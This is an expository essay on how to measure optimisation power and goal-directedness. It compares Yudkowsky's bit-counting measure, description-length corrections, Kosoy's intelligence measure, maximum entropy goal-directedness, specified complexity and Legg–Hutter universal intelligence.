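A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* suggested measuring outcomes with a Solomonoff prior, a form of the universal distribution, on a simple reference machine. This would reduce the number of bits assigned to the constant strings from nearly ten million to roughly the length of a short program, in line with Toby's intuition. But it would also reduce the number assigned to the travelling-salesman target in the same way, which contradicts his intuition.

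A program that prints ten million 1s gets almost the highest score possible, which remains awkward. In *How to measure optimisation power*, one participant sees no point in a measure that can "award a brain-dead algorithm full marks". Another, discussing a simple algorithm described by the AI researcher Shane Legg, answers that such an algorithm does have immense optimisation power, but that its power would fall close to zero if competent opponents tried to stop it. That answer is consistent, but it gives the algorithm a separate score for each situation, so we can't infer from the score for an undisturbed printer what the program would achieve if someone interfered with the printer.

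### A hundred games of chess

The two quantities also diverge when a task is repeated. Suppose a player who picks legal moves at random would beat a certain opponent once in 2²⁰ games, or about once in a million. Winning one game is then worth 20 bits. If the default results of the games are independent, the default probability of winning every game in a hundred-game match is (2⁻²⁰)¹⁰⁰, so winning them all is worth 2,000 bits.

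The description of the goal hardly gets longer as the number of required wins grows. A program that tests for one win needs only a loop and the number 100 to test for a hundred wins. That number takes seven bits in binary, plus a few more to mark where it ends. For a million games, the power is 20 million bits, and the number takes 20 bits plus its end marker. Requiring n wins multiplies the power by n but adds only a little more than log₂ n bits to the description.

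The games need to be independent only under the default distribution, not when the winner plays them. If neither the player nor the opponent uses randomness or remembers earlier games, they may play the same game a hundred times, and the player still scores 2,000 bits. The score can be much lower if the default results depend on each other. Suppose the opponent has one chance in 1,024 of missing the whole match and forfeiting every game. A random player then wins all hundred games with a probability of at least 1/1,024, so winning them all is worth at most 10 bits.

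The 2,000 bits therefore measure how improbable the complete set of results is by default, while the description length measures how much one has to specify to define success. Neither measures the quality of the player's method. Yudkowsky touches on this when he discusses IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which was programmed once but has to optimise each game afresh. People who see an obvious program for a whole class of problems will be no more impressed by all its solutions together than by the writing of the program. If any length is relevant to that judgement, it is the length of the player's program, and the code of a strong chess program is much longer than the rules of chess plus the word "win".

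Another commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* found it strange that a machine should become more powerful by doing the same thing again. The commenter's example was a puzzle with eight states, of which six are equally bad, x₇ is better and x₈ is best. A machine that always reaches x₈ scores 3 bits on one puzzle and 6 bits on two. The commenter didn't find it odd that a person's power should grow with the number of chess games they play in a lifetime, since each game is a separate part of the world that the person affects. But it seemed wrong to the commenter that uploading someone's brain and running it a hundred times in the same universe should multiply that person's power by a hundred.

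Dividing the total by the number of runs removes the growth, but the average still depends on luck. Suppose a second machine reaches x₇ twice and x₈ once. Its scores are 2, 2 and 3 bits, which average 2.33. If it would reach x₈ in 99.99% of a long series of runs, its expected score is 2.9999 bits, and the three observed runs make it look much weaker than it is. The commenter proposed calling the total over actual runs "optimization pressure exerted" and reserving "optimization power" for the expected score. Under this proposal, a player certain to win each chess game has a power of 20 bits however long the match is, and exerts 2,000 bits of pressure over a hundred games.

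The total could also be normalised by time. Richard Kennaway considered bits per second in a comment on a repost of Yudkowsky's essay by MinibearRex (2012), *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power*. He noted that the score would then be proportional to clock speed, but that speeding up a desk calculator a billionfold would not make it intelligent. Bits per game avoid this problem, provided that everyone agrees on what counts as one game.

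An average per game also distinguishes several small tasks from one large task, which the total does not. Yudkowsky compares a mind that achieves 40 bits using a trillion operations with one that achieves 80 bits using two trillion. The ratios are equal, but he suspects that the second mind is better designed. Whether it is depends on whether the 80 bits came from one task or several. A blind searcher that can check each task separately needs about 2 × 2⁴⁰ tries, or two trillion, to complete two 40-bit tasks. It needs about 2⁸⁰ tries, which is more than 10²⁴, to complete a single 80-bit task. For the same reason, a random player who may replay each chess game until it is won needs about 105 million games to win all hundred. A random player who learns only whether the entire match was a clean sweep needs about 2²⁰⁰⁰ matches.

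### The inequality between the two quantities

The count and the description length can differ by any amount, but the complexity of the states in the target connects them. If x is any state in a finite set A, then

K(x) ≤ K(A) + log₂|A| + c,

where |A| is the number of states in A and c does not depend on x or A. As before, the right-hand side is the length of a description that lists A and then gives x's position in the list. The position takes log₂|A| bits, rounded up, and needs no end marker, because a program that has listed A knows how many bits to read. The constant c covers the rounding and the fixed instructions that join the parts.

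For the four sets of 1,000-bit strings, the lengths are as follows, if we treat the number 1,000 as known and ignore the constants.

| Target set | K(A) | log₂ of the number of strings | Upper bound on K(x) | K(x) for a typical member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All bits the same | 2 | 1 | 3 | a few bits |
| r, or r flipped | 1,001 | 1 | 1,002 | about 1,000 |
| First bit is 1 | 2 | 999 | 1,001 | about 1,000 |
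| Even number of 1s in r's places | 1,002 | 999 | 2,001 | about 1,000 |

The bound is nearly exact for typical members of the first three sets. For the fourth set, it is at least about 1,000 bits too high for every member, because a program can print any 1,000-bit string by including it in full.

We can bring in optimisation power by assuming that the states are strings of N bits with equal weights. The power of hitting A is then N − log₂|A|, and the inequality becomes

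OP ≤ K(A) + (N − K(x)) + c.

The term in brackets is the number of bits saved by compressing x. The inequality holds for every x in A, so the power can greatly exceed the description length only if every state in the target is highly compressible. For the constant strings, the power exceeds the description length by 997 bits, and compressing either string saves about that many.

When the bound is tight, the power minus the description length equals the compression saving, up to a constant. The two measures then agree, up to that constant, if the outcome has no pattern and so cannot be compressed. For r and its flipped version, for example, the power is 999 bits and the description length is 1,001 bits. For a typical string that begins with 1, they are 1 bit and 2 bits.

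The bound can be slack for two reasons. With K(x | A) for the length of the shortest program that outputs x when it receives the shortest program for A as input, and K(A | x) for the reverse, a standard identity gives

K(A) + log₂|A| − K(x) = (log₂|A| − K(x | A)) + K(A | x),

up to a constant. The first term on the right is large if x is unusually simple for a member of A. The string of 1,000 1s belongs to the set of strings that begin with 1, but it is far simpler than most of them. An optimiser that produces it gets one bit for meeting that goal, and the rest of the pattern earns nothing. The second term is large if the description of A contains information that one can't recover from x. In the fourth set, a string that meets the condition reveals almost nothing about r. The goal is long to state because of r, yet half of all strings satisfy it.

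The inequality also helps with Toby's song, where nobody can count the target set directly. MP3 files are already compressed, so suppose that at least one pleasant song of ten million bits has no description shorter than nine million bits, and that a program of one million bits could list all the pleasant files. There must then be at least about 2⁸'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ of them, so the song counts as at most about two million bits of optimisation. Both assumptions are guesses, but they show how much larger the set of songs could be than Toby's "millions of times".

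For the chess match, a similar bound holds with a default distribution P in place of equal weights. A suitable code for random play gives a record x about −log₂ P(x) bits. Knowing that x lies in A saves as many bits as the power of hitting A, at the cost of describing A, so

K(x) ≤ K(A) − log₂ P(x) − OP(A) + c,

if we treat P as known. Suppose a player wins a million games, makes 40 moves in each, and has 32 legal moves to choose from every time. We take the opponent's program as known and suppose that it varies its play from game to game. The player's moves take 5 bits each under random play, or 200 million bits in total. Learning that the player won every game reduces this to 180 million bits plus the short description of the goal. If the player is a program of ten million bits that uses no randomness, one can reproduce the whole record from that program and the number of games, in little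 more than ten million bits. The bound is then slack by about 170 million bits, because the player's moves follow a pattern that the fact of winning does not reveal.

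## Correcting the count for the complexity of the target

If we choose the target after seeing the outcome, any sequence of thirty coin tosses can count as 30 bits of optimisation power. Hanson raised this problem in a comment on *Optimization* and added that it seems to cause little trouble in practice.

Yudkowsky suggests why in his reply about message length. Most things we call optimisers keep the same preferences for longer than we watch them, and optimisers of the same kind, such as humans, often have similar preferences. A preference inferred from early observations therefore helps to predict later ones. Suppose a coin is tossed thirty times in each of ten rounds and gives the same irregular string every round. A literal record takes 300 bits. A message that states the string once, as the coin's "preference", and adds that it occurs ten times takes little more than 30. After one round,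 stating the preference takes as many bits as the literal record, so it doesn't shorten the message.

With a single outcome, there are no later rounds to predict. Altair discusses this case in *Draft: Detecting optimization*, starting from the worry that every trajectory seems to optimise strongly for whatever state it ends in. Altair compares this to a puzzle about coins. A fair coin is as likely to give twenty heads as any other specific sequence of twenty flips, yet seeing twenty heads convinces us that the coin is not fair.

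Bayes' theorem explains the difference. Suppose one coin in a thousand always lands heads. A fair coin gives twenty heads in a row about once in a million tries, so after seeing twenty heads we should put the odds at about 1,000 to 1 that the coin always lands heads. A coin could also be rigged to produce one particular irregular sequence. But there are about a million sequences of twenty flips, so if one coin in a thousand is rigged for a sequence chosen at random, only about one in a billion is rigged for this one. Seeing that sequence multiplies the odds that the coin is rigged for it by a million, which raises them only to about one in a thousand.

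Altair uses Kolmogorov complexity in place of the intuition that some states look special. The rival hypotheses are programs, and shorter programs get more prior weight. A state that a short program can produce, such as a sequence of coin tosses that matches the binary digits of pi, is then evidence against chance even if nobody has noticed the pattern. Altair also expects real optimisers to have compressible orderings, because any representation of the ordering inside the process has to be much smaller than the state of the whole system.

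### Power net of description length

We can apply the same idea to targets by subtracting the cost of stating them. Before looking at the outcome, choose a default distribution P and a prefix code for predicates, in which no codeword is the beginning of another. If L(A) is the length of the codeword for A, the power net of description length is

Net(A) = −log₂ P(A) − L(A).

The net score has a Bayesian interpretation. Suppose the prior odds that there is an optimiser aiming at A, rather than no optimiser, are 2^(−L(A)), and that this optimiser always reaches A but leaves the relative probabilities of the outcomes inside A unchanged. Each of those outcomes is then 1/P(A) times as likely with the optimiser as without it, so seeing one of them changes the odds to 2^Net(A), which favours the optimiser if the net score is positive.

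There is also a guarantee that needs no assumptions about optimisers. By default, the chance that the outcome satisfies any predicate with a net score of g bits or more is at most 2^(−g). The proof has three steps:

1. If Net(A) is at least g, then P(A) is at most 2^(−g) × 2^(−L(A)).
2. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. This is the union bound. The chance of landing in any of the high-scoring predicates is therefore at most 2^(−g) times the sum of 2^(−L(A)) over those predicates.
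3. That sum is at most 1, for the same reason that the probabilities of all programs on a prefix machine add up to at most 1. This is Kraft's inequality.

The shortest programs on a prefix machine also form a prefix code, so Kolmogorov complexity can serve as L(A).

Because of the union bound, the guarantee holds even if we look at the outcome first and then pick whichever predicate in the language gives the most optimisation power, provided that we chose the language beforehand.

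A small code for thirty coin tosses shows how this works. After the prefix 00, one more bit selects "all heads" or "all tails". After 01, five more bits give the number k in "at least k heads". After 1, thirty more bits spell out an exact string. The three groups of codewords contribute 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 to the sum in Kraft's inequality.

| Predicate | Power | Description length | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
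| All heads | 30 bits | 3 bits | 27 bits |
| At least 24 heads | 10.45 bits | 7 bits | 3.45 bits |
| One exact irregular string | 30 bits | 31 bits | −1 bit |

The correction leaves all heads with nearly all of its power and the irregular string with none. Only two outcomes, all heads and all tails, can score 27 bits, and their combined probability is 2⁻²⁹, which is within the bound of 2⁻²⁷. The bound is much looser at 3.45 bits, where it allows a probability of about 1 in 11 but the true probability is about 1 in 1,400. It is loose because the union bound counts overlapping predicates such as "at least 24 heads" and "at least 25 heads" as though they were disjoint, and because half of the code's total weight goes to exact strings that never reach a positive score.

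When we score outcomes with a ranking, we don't need to subtract the five bits that state the threshold. Under any fixed ranking, the default outcome scores s bits or more with probability at most 2^(−s), so the same proof works if we subtract only the length of the ranking's description. "More heads is better" takes 2 bits to describe, so a result of 24 heads has a net score of 8.45 bits.

Someone who sees the irregular string first can give it a net score of 29 bits by designing a code with a one-bit codeword for it, so the code has to be chosen before the outcome is known. Even among codes chosen beforehand, the invariance theorem allows scores to differ by the length of an interpreter. Switching between ordinary languages could therefore eliminate a net score of a few bits, but not one of a million bits.

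### The best target for a given outcome

If we use Kolmogorov complexity for the description length, we can work out the highest net score that any predicate could give an outcome. Let the states be strings of N bits with equal weights. The inequality from the previous section becomes

OP − K(A) ≤ N − K(x) + c

for every set A that contains x. The left-hand side is the net score of A, and N − K(x) is the number of bits saved by compressing x. The predicate "is exactly x" attains that saving to within a constant, so no other predicate can do much better. Choosing the best target afterwards therefore amounts to asking how compressible the outcome is, as Altair proposes. If the saving is no more than a fixed constant, x is algorithmically random in the sense of *Tighter Bounds for Algorithmic Complexity Estimation Using a Reusable Code-Based Block Decomposition* (2026), and no goal can make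 it look optimised by more than a constant.

Altair goes further and suggests, in a note for an unwritten section, that optimising by any computable criterion will show up as a decrease in complexity. The inequality supports the weaker claim that a state that hits a target with a net score of g is at least g − c bits simpler than a typical state. It need not be simpler than the state that came before it.

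Suppose a memory of 1,000 bits starts with every bit at 0. A process sets every second bit to 1 and fills the rest with noise. With equal weights on all states, hitting the target "every second bit is 1" takes 500 bits of optimisation power, but the complexity of the memory's state rises from a few bits to about 500. The blank memory already had a best net score of nearly 1,000 bits. A test based only on the complexity of the final state would therefore score the blank memory higher than the one the process had changed.

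### Simplicity as a weight and as a charge

The universal distribution in the previous section also uses description length, but to give simple outcomes more weight. A simple target therefore scores low there, because it is easy to hit by default, whereas it scores high under the net score because its description is short. Suppose that a string of 1,000 ones has a 10-bit program, that a random string r has no program shorter than 1,000 bits, and that each target contains only the string itself. Ignoring constants, the scores are as follows.

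| Target | Equal weights | Equal weights, net of description length | Universal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ones | 1,000 bits | 990 bits | 10 bits |
| The random string r | 1,000 bits | 0 bits | 1,000 bits |

The two corrections answer different objections. Toby objected that printing a constant string is too easy to deserve a high score. Universal weights lower that score but leave r with its full 1,000 bits. Hanson objected that we can invent a preference to fit anything. Subtracting the length of the target's description lowers the score for r but leaves the constant string with almost all of its bits.

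Applying both corrections to the same target removes almost all of the score. Under universal weights, hitting A takes at most K(A) + c bits of power, so subtracting K(A) leaves at most c bits for any target. The combination is useful only if a goal is short to state but no short program can find anything that meets it. An influential definition of intelligence relies on goals of this kind.

### Kosoy's goal-directed intelligence

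Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, applies the correction to policies instead of world-states. A policy is a rule that chooses the next action on the basis of everything the agent has done and observed so far. In Kosoy's definition, a policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are a prior ζ and a utility function U such that

K(π′) ≥ D(ζ₀‖ζ) + K(U) + g

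for every policy π′ whose expected utility is at least as high as that of π. The terms work as follows:

- *The utility function U* scores each history of actions and observations. K(U) is the length of the shortest program for it.
- *The prior ζ* says which observations the agent should expect after each action. We use it to calculate expected utility.
- *The divergence D(ζ₀‖ζ)* measures how far ζ is from ζ₀, the Solomonoff prior, which gives more weight to environments that short programs can simulate. It is the charge for attributing unusual beliefs to the agent.
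- *The complexity K(π′)* is the length of the shortest program for a rival policy that does at least as well.
- *The margin g* is the number of bits by which every such rival must exceed the beliefs and the goal together.

Without the two complexity penalties, the definition would be trivial. Any policy is optimal for a utility function that rewards following that policy, and also for a prior on which any deviation leads to disaster. The utility function is like the irregular coin string, because it contains a full copy of the policy, so K(U) is about as large as K(π) and g is about zero. Armstrong and Mindermann used such utility functions to argue that we cannot infer what an agent wants from its behaviour alone. Kosoy disagrees in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda: Status 2023*, because the penalty on the utility function's complexity rules out such contrived explanations.

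That post gives a newer version, the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure (ADAM). It derives the prior from a chosen universal machine M and replaces the two penalties with K(U, M), the length of a joint description of the utility function and the machine. The score of π is the length of the shortest policy that does at least as well, minus K(U, M), for whichever U and M make this difference largest. Since π does at least as well as itself, its score cannot exceed the length of its own program by more than a constant. For a fixed U and M, a policy with a higher score also has a higher expected utility.

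Kosoy lists a variant that is exactly a power net of description length, with policies as the outcomes:

g′(π) = max over U and M of [ −log₂ Pr(π′ does at least as well as π) − K(U, M) ],

where π′ comes from a universal distribution over policies. The first term is optimisation power with universal weights, and the second is the charge for the goal and the prior. The union bound applies as it did to rankings, so a policy drawn at random from the same distribution has a g′ of at least g with probability at most 2^(−g). Nobody has settled whether g and g′ agree up to a constant. Kosoy slightly prefers g, and conjectures that a computable process with access to random bits can't, on average, produce policies whose g is much larger than the length of its own program.

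### Why running time has to count

Both versions ignore how long a program runs, which causes a problem if we replace the Solomonoff prior with a computable model, such as a chess opponent whose program we know. A simple program can examine every continuation of the game and choose the best move. It contains the rules and goal of chess, the opponent's program and a search loop, so its length is at most K(U) + K(ζ) + c. It does at least as well as any other player. Any player's score for this goal and this prior is therefore at most c, and a grandmaster's score can't exceed a beginner's by more than that constant.

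The Solomonoff prior prevents this collapse because no program can compute it. In the comments on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda: Status 2023*, a reader proposed a policy that tries all state machines up to some size and imitates the best. Kosoy answered that no algorithm can measure how well each machine does under this prior. One can approximate the answer with some digits of Chaitin's constant, the probability that a random program halts, but including those digits makes the policy's program longer. The reader also suggested requiring that comparisons between utilities be computable. Kosoy replied that utility could then depend on only finitely many steps, so the optimal policy would have a finite description and g would have an upper limit.

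This defence makes the score depend on how closely a policy approaches an uncomputable ideal, but real tasks are usually hard because the search takes too long. Another commenter described an agent that searches for good policies up to some limit n and improves as n grows. Its program can be short even when n is enormous, because very large numbers can have short definitions, for instance through the fast-growing Ackermann function. The agent could therefore optimise extremely well and still get a low score. Kosoy called this an important point and said that the version without time limits is only a toy model.

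Kosoy's bounded version replaces program length with a weighted sum of five terms: the program's length, the logarithms of the time and memory needed to run the policy, and the logarithms of the time and memory needed to prepare it, which corresponds to training. Because of the logarithms, trying every string of n bits adds about as much to the sum as writing n bits into the program.

For chess, the effect depends greatly on the penalty for running time. There are roughly 2¹⁴⁸ legal positions. If each doubling of the running time adds one bit, the penalty for a program that works through all of them is about 148 bits on top of its length, and the ceiling on a chess player's score rises by the same amount. If each doubling adds ten bits, the ceiling rises by about 1,480 bits. Running time has to count, but Kosoy doesn't specify the penalties, so somebody has to choose them as well as the language.

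### Restricting the goals instead

Instead of charging for complicated goals, we can exclude them. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, define maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures how well the hypothesis that a system pursues some utility function predicts its actions. For each level of expected utility that a policy could achieve, they find the policies that achieve it while acting as randomly as possible. MEG is the predictive score of the best of these models:

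MEG = max over models of the average of Σ [ log(model's probability of the action taken) − log(1/number of available actions) ],

where the sum runs over the decisions and the average is over the system's actual behaviour. A score of zero means that the utility function predicts no better than uniform guessing.

In their first example, a mouse moves left or right to reach some cheese. If it moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8, MEG is 0.19 in natural-logarithm units (nats), or 0.28 bits. If it always moves towards the cheese, MEG is 0.69 nats, or exactly 1 bit. A mouse that always avoids the cheese gets the same score, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. MEG also agrees with counting in simple cases. If k of n actions are equally good and the system always picks one of them, MEG is log(n/k), which is the optimisation power when every action has equal weight.

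When the utility function is unknown, MEG takes the highest score in a chosen class of utility functions. But if that class includes every utility function of the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, just as any string of coin flips hits a target drawn around it. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting utility depend only on selected variables, such as the agent's position in a grid. They mention penalising complex utility functions as an alternative.

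A class of 1,024 goals resembles a code that assigns 10 bits to each of those goals and cannot encode any others. The net score would subtract those 10 bits, but MEG does not. This matters when MEG is estimated from a few trajectories, because a larger class is more likely to contain a goal that fits random behaviour by chance. In the MEG experiments, the class is a small neural network with adjustable weights, so there is no obvious number of goals from which to calculate a penalty.

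One experiment varies the size of the goal in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid in which an agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right without stepping onto a cliff along the top edge. With probability 0.3, wind pushes the agent one square further up than intended. A goal square gives a reward of 10, a cliff square −10 and any other square −1. MacDermott and colleagues extended the goal region from one square to two, three and four, and computed MEG for an optimal policy in each case.

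| Length of goal region | MEG for the actual reward | MEG for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

They report that MEG for the actual reward falls as the task gets easier. It falls by half overall, as a measure of target size should, but rises between three squares and four. The right-hand column stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its behaviour better than the actual reward does.

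The algorithm has chosen a smaller target that includes the place the agent went, but a penalty for describing that target would probably not reverse the result. With four goal squares, the narrower goal gains 16.5 nats, or about 24 bits, whereas naming even two of the 40 squares takes less than 11 bits. The search for the best utility function can also get stuck, so the right-hand column gives only lower bounds. That probably explains why the best function found in the first row scores less than the actual reward.

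MEG also depends on its model of mistakes. In another CliffWorld experiment, a policy that acted at random a tenth of the time had a MEG of only 2.4 for the environment's reward. This is probably because mistakes that lose more reward are rarer in MEG's model, whereas this policy makes large and small mistakes equally often.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises the definition as too permissive. It argues that a measure should distinguish between aiming at a goal and being able to reach it, since an agent might otherwise count as directed towards things it cannot influence. MEG already gives zero for any utility function that the system's decisions cannot affect, so a stone that "craves" cheese scores zero. But the paper argues that whether a mouse counts as collecting black holes still depends on our ontology, meaning what we think the world contains. A count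 of world-states similarly depends on which states we list.

Later measures for language models depend less on the size of the target. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares how well an agent performs on tasks such as building towers of blocks with how well it would perform if it fully used its abilities. A score of 0 means random performance and 1 means full use, so an agent can score 1 without solving a task perfectly. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) measures how often a language model agent takes an optimal action in a grid, and how far its choices are from the optimal policy. This accuracy fell as grids got larger and had more obstacles. MEG's maximum instead rises with the number of decisions, because a longer task can provide more evidence of a goal.

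A high score does not identify the goal either. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that MEG shows only that maximising some utility function approximates the behaviour well, and that this function need not be the agent's own. Kosoy conjectured that, for perfect agents, two utility functions with the same ideal policy must be equivalent in a certain local sense. A reader of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda: Status 2023* suggested altering utility only where the optimal policy never goes. For example, one can set the utility to zero after an action that the agent never takes. Kosoy agreed that this refutes the conjecture as stated.

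### Specified complexity

A formula very similar to the net score appears in arguments for intelligent design, the view that some features of living things require a designer. The philosopher and mathematician William Dembski claims that an event shows design if it is very improbable and also matches a pattern that one can describe independently of it. Dembski calls this property specified complexity, or "complex specified information". *Order, Organization, and Randomness* discusses a later version by Ewert, Dembski and Marks, "algorithmic specified complexity", and calls it a mathematically hybrid entity. It combines a probability with a program length:

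−log₂ P(x) − K(x | C),

where C is background knowledge that the program may use. Apart from C, this is the net score of the target "is exactly x". The proof from Kraft's inequality applies here too, so chance alone rarely produces a high value.

Dembski's conclusions go much further than that bound. As Elsberry and Shallit (2011) recount in *Information theory, evolutionary computation, and Dembski's "complex specified information"*, he holds that neither chance and natural laws nor evolutionary computation can generate complex specified information, and that the flagellum of *E. coli* therefore has no natural explanation. In their abstract, they report significant errors in his reasoning and find no reason to accept his claims. TalkOrigins' *Not a Free Lunch But a Box of Chocolates* objects that Dembski defines the concept equivocally and that his proposed law of conservation of information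 has no basis.

The inference fails because a high value of the formula is evidence only against the distribution P used to calculate it. We can learn little about a flagellum's probability under natural selection from the probability that its proteins come together at random. A high value also requires K(x | C) to be small compared with −log₂ P(x), which means that a comparatively short program produces x from the background knowledge, so a high value can hardly show that no mechanical process could have produced x. *An Algorithmic Information Theory Critique of Statistical Arguments for Intelligent Design* (2009) instead proposes a universal test of randomness, which measures how compressible an outcome is and leaves open what produced the order.

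The same caution applies to optimisers, since a high net score excludes the default but does not show that anything was aiming at the target. Altair suggests also checking whether the process still reaches the target in other environments, and whether its internal structure includes parts such as an explicit criterion, sensors and actuators. Suppose thirty coins on a table all show heads. They may have come out of a packet that way, or someone may be turning them over. The net score is 27 bits in both cases. If we turn three coins to tails and come back later, those three will still show tails if the coins came from the packet, but will show heads again if someone is turning them over.

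## General capability as success across many goals

A process can score highly for one target without being able to do anything else, even if we subtract the length of the target's description. A program that prints ten million 1s scores nearly ten million bits, but it would print the same string if the target were a song. To measure general capability, we have to look at results for many goals and decide how much each goal counts.

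In the comments on *Optimization*, Shane Legg objected that bits do not measure difficulty, since a smooth slope can lead to a tiny target while other slopes lead away from a larger one. Another commenter proposed converting the hard space into the terms of the easy one before comparing them. Legg agreed that this is possible, since one can list the points from best to worst and pick the first, but making that list requires solving the problem first.

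Yudkowsky kept optimisation power separate from difficulty, as he later did with Toby's tasks. But he added that optimisation may only become interesting when a process has to work across several domains or deal with unknown ones.

### Efficient cross-domain optimisation

In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky describes his notion of intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". This requires a process to work on unfamiliar kinds of problem, as well as to have a high ratio of optimisation power to resources. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither can do the other's job. A human who has watched both can build a dam with a honeycomb structure. Yudkowsky considers Deep Blue narrow in the same way as the bee and the beaver. If the rules had let Kasparov win by any means, he could have kicked the computer off the table. That takes far less optimisation than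 winning at chess, but Deep Blue could not have modelled or resisted it.

Dividing by resources doesn't work if we take it literally. A process that uses one operation to land in the better half of a space scores one bit per operation. A mind that achieves 40 bits with a trillion operations scores 25 billion times less. Hanson objected that the division makes little sense and suggested using economists' production function, which gives a system's output on a task as a function of its inputs and features. Yudkowsky conceded that his division was "handwaving" and that he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one mind ranks above another if it does better with the same resources.

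Even that ordering requires a way to compare resources. Computing time and memory come in interchangeable units, but knowledge does not. Yudkowsky gives the example of an essay that draws on a thousand memories, where it is unclear how much of a resource the writer has used. Market prices would supply a common unit, but only by relying on the intelligence of the traders who set them. A commenter proposed that something is a resource if it can serve several goals and using it for one makes it unavailable for the others. By that definition, we need to know the goals before we can list the resources.

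Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, leave resource limits out of their definition of intelligence. They consider such limits either superfluous, because every real system has them anyway, or wrong. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we would not call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. They treat efficiency, the amount of intelligence per unit of computation, as a separate and important quantity. I think they are right to separate the two, because a single ratio hides the differences in both capability and speed between a slow system that can do everything and a fast one that can do very little.

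Neither view determines which domains count. Toby remarked that the set presumably could not include all domains, because of the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that all search methods do equally well on average if every possible problem has equal weight. Yudkowsky accepts that no intelligence can optimise in all possible universes, and describes the human domain as something like fairly simple processes in orderly universes.

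### Equal weight on every predicate

Suppose we ignore this warning and give every goal, meaning every predicate on N world-states, the same weight. Picking a predicate at random is then equivalent to tossing a fair coin for each state to decide whether it satisfies the predicate. The share of states that satisfy the predicate averages one half, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√N). With a million states, the standard deviation is 0.05 percentage points, so almost every predicate covers between 49.8% and 50.2% of the states.

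Now take an agent that can bring about any one of m outcomes and can tell which of them satisfy the goal. It fails only if all m coins came up tails, so

P(success) = 1 − 2⁻ᵐ.

With ten outcomes to choose from, the agent succeeds 1,023 times in 1,024. Even an object that always produces the same outcome satisfies half of all goals. Achieving a typical goal counts as only about one bit of optimisation.

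Suppose Ann controls switches 1 and 2 on the panel of four switches, while the other two are stuck off. She can reach four states, so she can satisfy 15/16 of all predicates, or 93.75%. Someone who controls all four switches can satisfy 99.998%. Ann's inability to turn on switch 3 hardly affects her percentage when all predicates have equal weight, because most of the 65,536 predicates are patternless collections of states that include at least one of her four.

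We can make the goals harder by including each state with a small probability q instead of one half. The agent's chance of success is then

P(success) = 1 − (1 − q)ᵐ.

If the target contains exactly a share q of the states, the chance is slightly higher, but the difference is negligible when m is much smaller than N.

| Reachable outcomes, m | q = 1/2 | q = 1/1,000 | q = 1/1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
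| 1 | 50% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 1% | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 63% | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 63% |

Smaller targets separate the agents better, but m is the only property of an agent in the formula, so the score doesn't depend on what the outcomes are or whether anyone might want them. For example, someone who can choose among a thousand arrangements of dust on a shelf gets the same score as someone who can choose among a thousand medicines.

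If the agent has to test outcomes to find out whether they satisfy the goal, m becomes the number of tests it can run. For random predicates, the order of the tests doesn't matter, because each new state satisfies the goal with probability q regardless of earlier results. A clever search method therefore has no advantage over a random one, as long as neither repeats a test.

English (2000), in *Optimization Is Easy and Learning Is Hard In the Typical Function*, reaches the same conclusion for individual functions rather than on average. He represents a function as a long binary string that lists its value at every point. Almost all long strings, like almost all predicates, are nearly incompressible. In such a string, about half of the values lie in the better half of the possible range, about a quarter in the best quarter, and so on. The same is true of the values that any short search program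 reads, because an obvious imbalance among them would make the string compressible. Good values are therefore common wherever the program looks.

English gives a numerical example in which a function has about four billion points, and one point in 100,000 has a good enough value. For all but about 4.5 in 100,000 of the possible orders of visiting the points, at least one of the first million is good enough, which agrees with the formula for q = 1/100,000 and m = 1,000,000. English concludes that, for the vast majority of functions, no strategy is better than visiting many points as fast as possible.

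If a program has to guess each value of a nearly incompressible function before reading it, learning from earlier values does not help, and its guesses are no more accurate than chance. A program can do better on a particular function by containing information about it, but the program's length limits how much it can contain. Weighting all goals equally therefore rewards the ability to try many things and gives almost no credit for noticing patterns.

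Legg had told Yudkowsky that only a strong believer in the no-free-lunch theorem could reject his objection. The derivation shows why. If all predicates carry equal weight, any method needs about 2ᵇ tests to find a b-bit target, so the number of bits measures the difficulty of the search. Legg's slopes matter only if structured goals carry more weight than their tiny share of all possible goals would give them.

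However, structured functions can still be hard to search. English points out that the simplest non-constant functions are the hardest to optimise. They give one point a good value and all others the same bad value, so a search has to visit half the points on average.

### Weighting environments by simplicity

Legg and Hutter give simpler problems more weight. They start from the informal idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and define the universal intelligence of an agent π as

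Υ(π) = Σ 2⁻ᴷ⁽ᵘ⁾ V(π, u), summed over every environment u in E.

- *An environment u* receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, possibly at random.
- *The set E* contains every environment whose probabilities a program can compute and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- *The value V(π, u)* is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
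- *The term K(u)* is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

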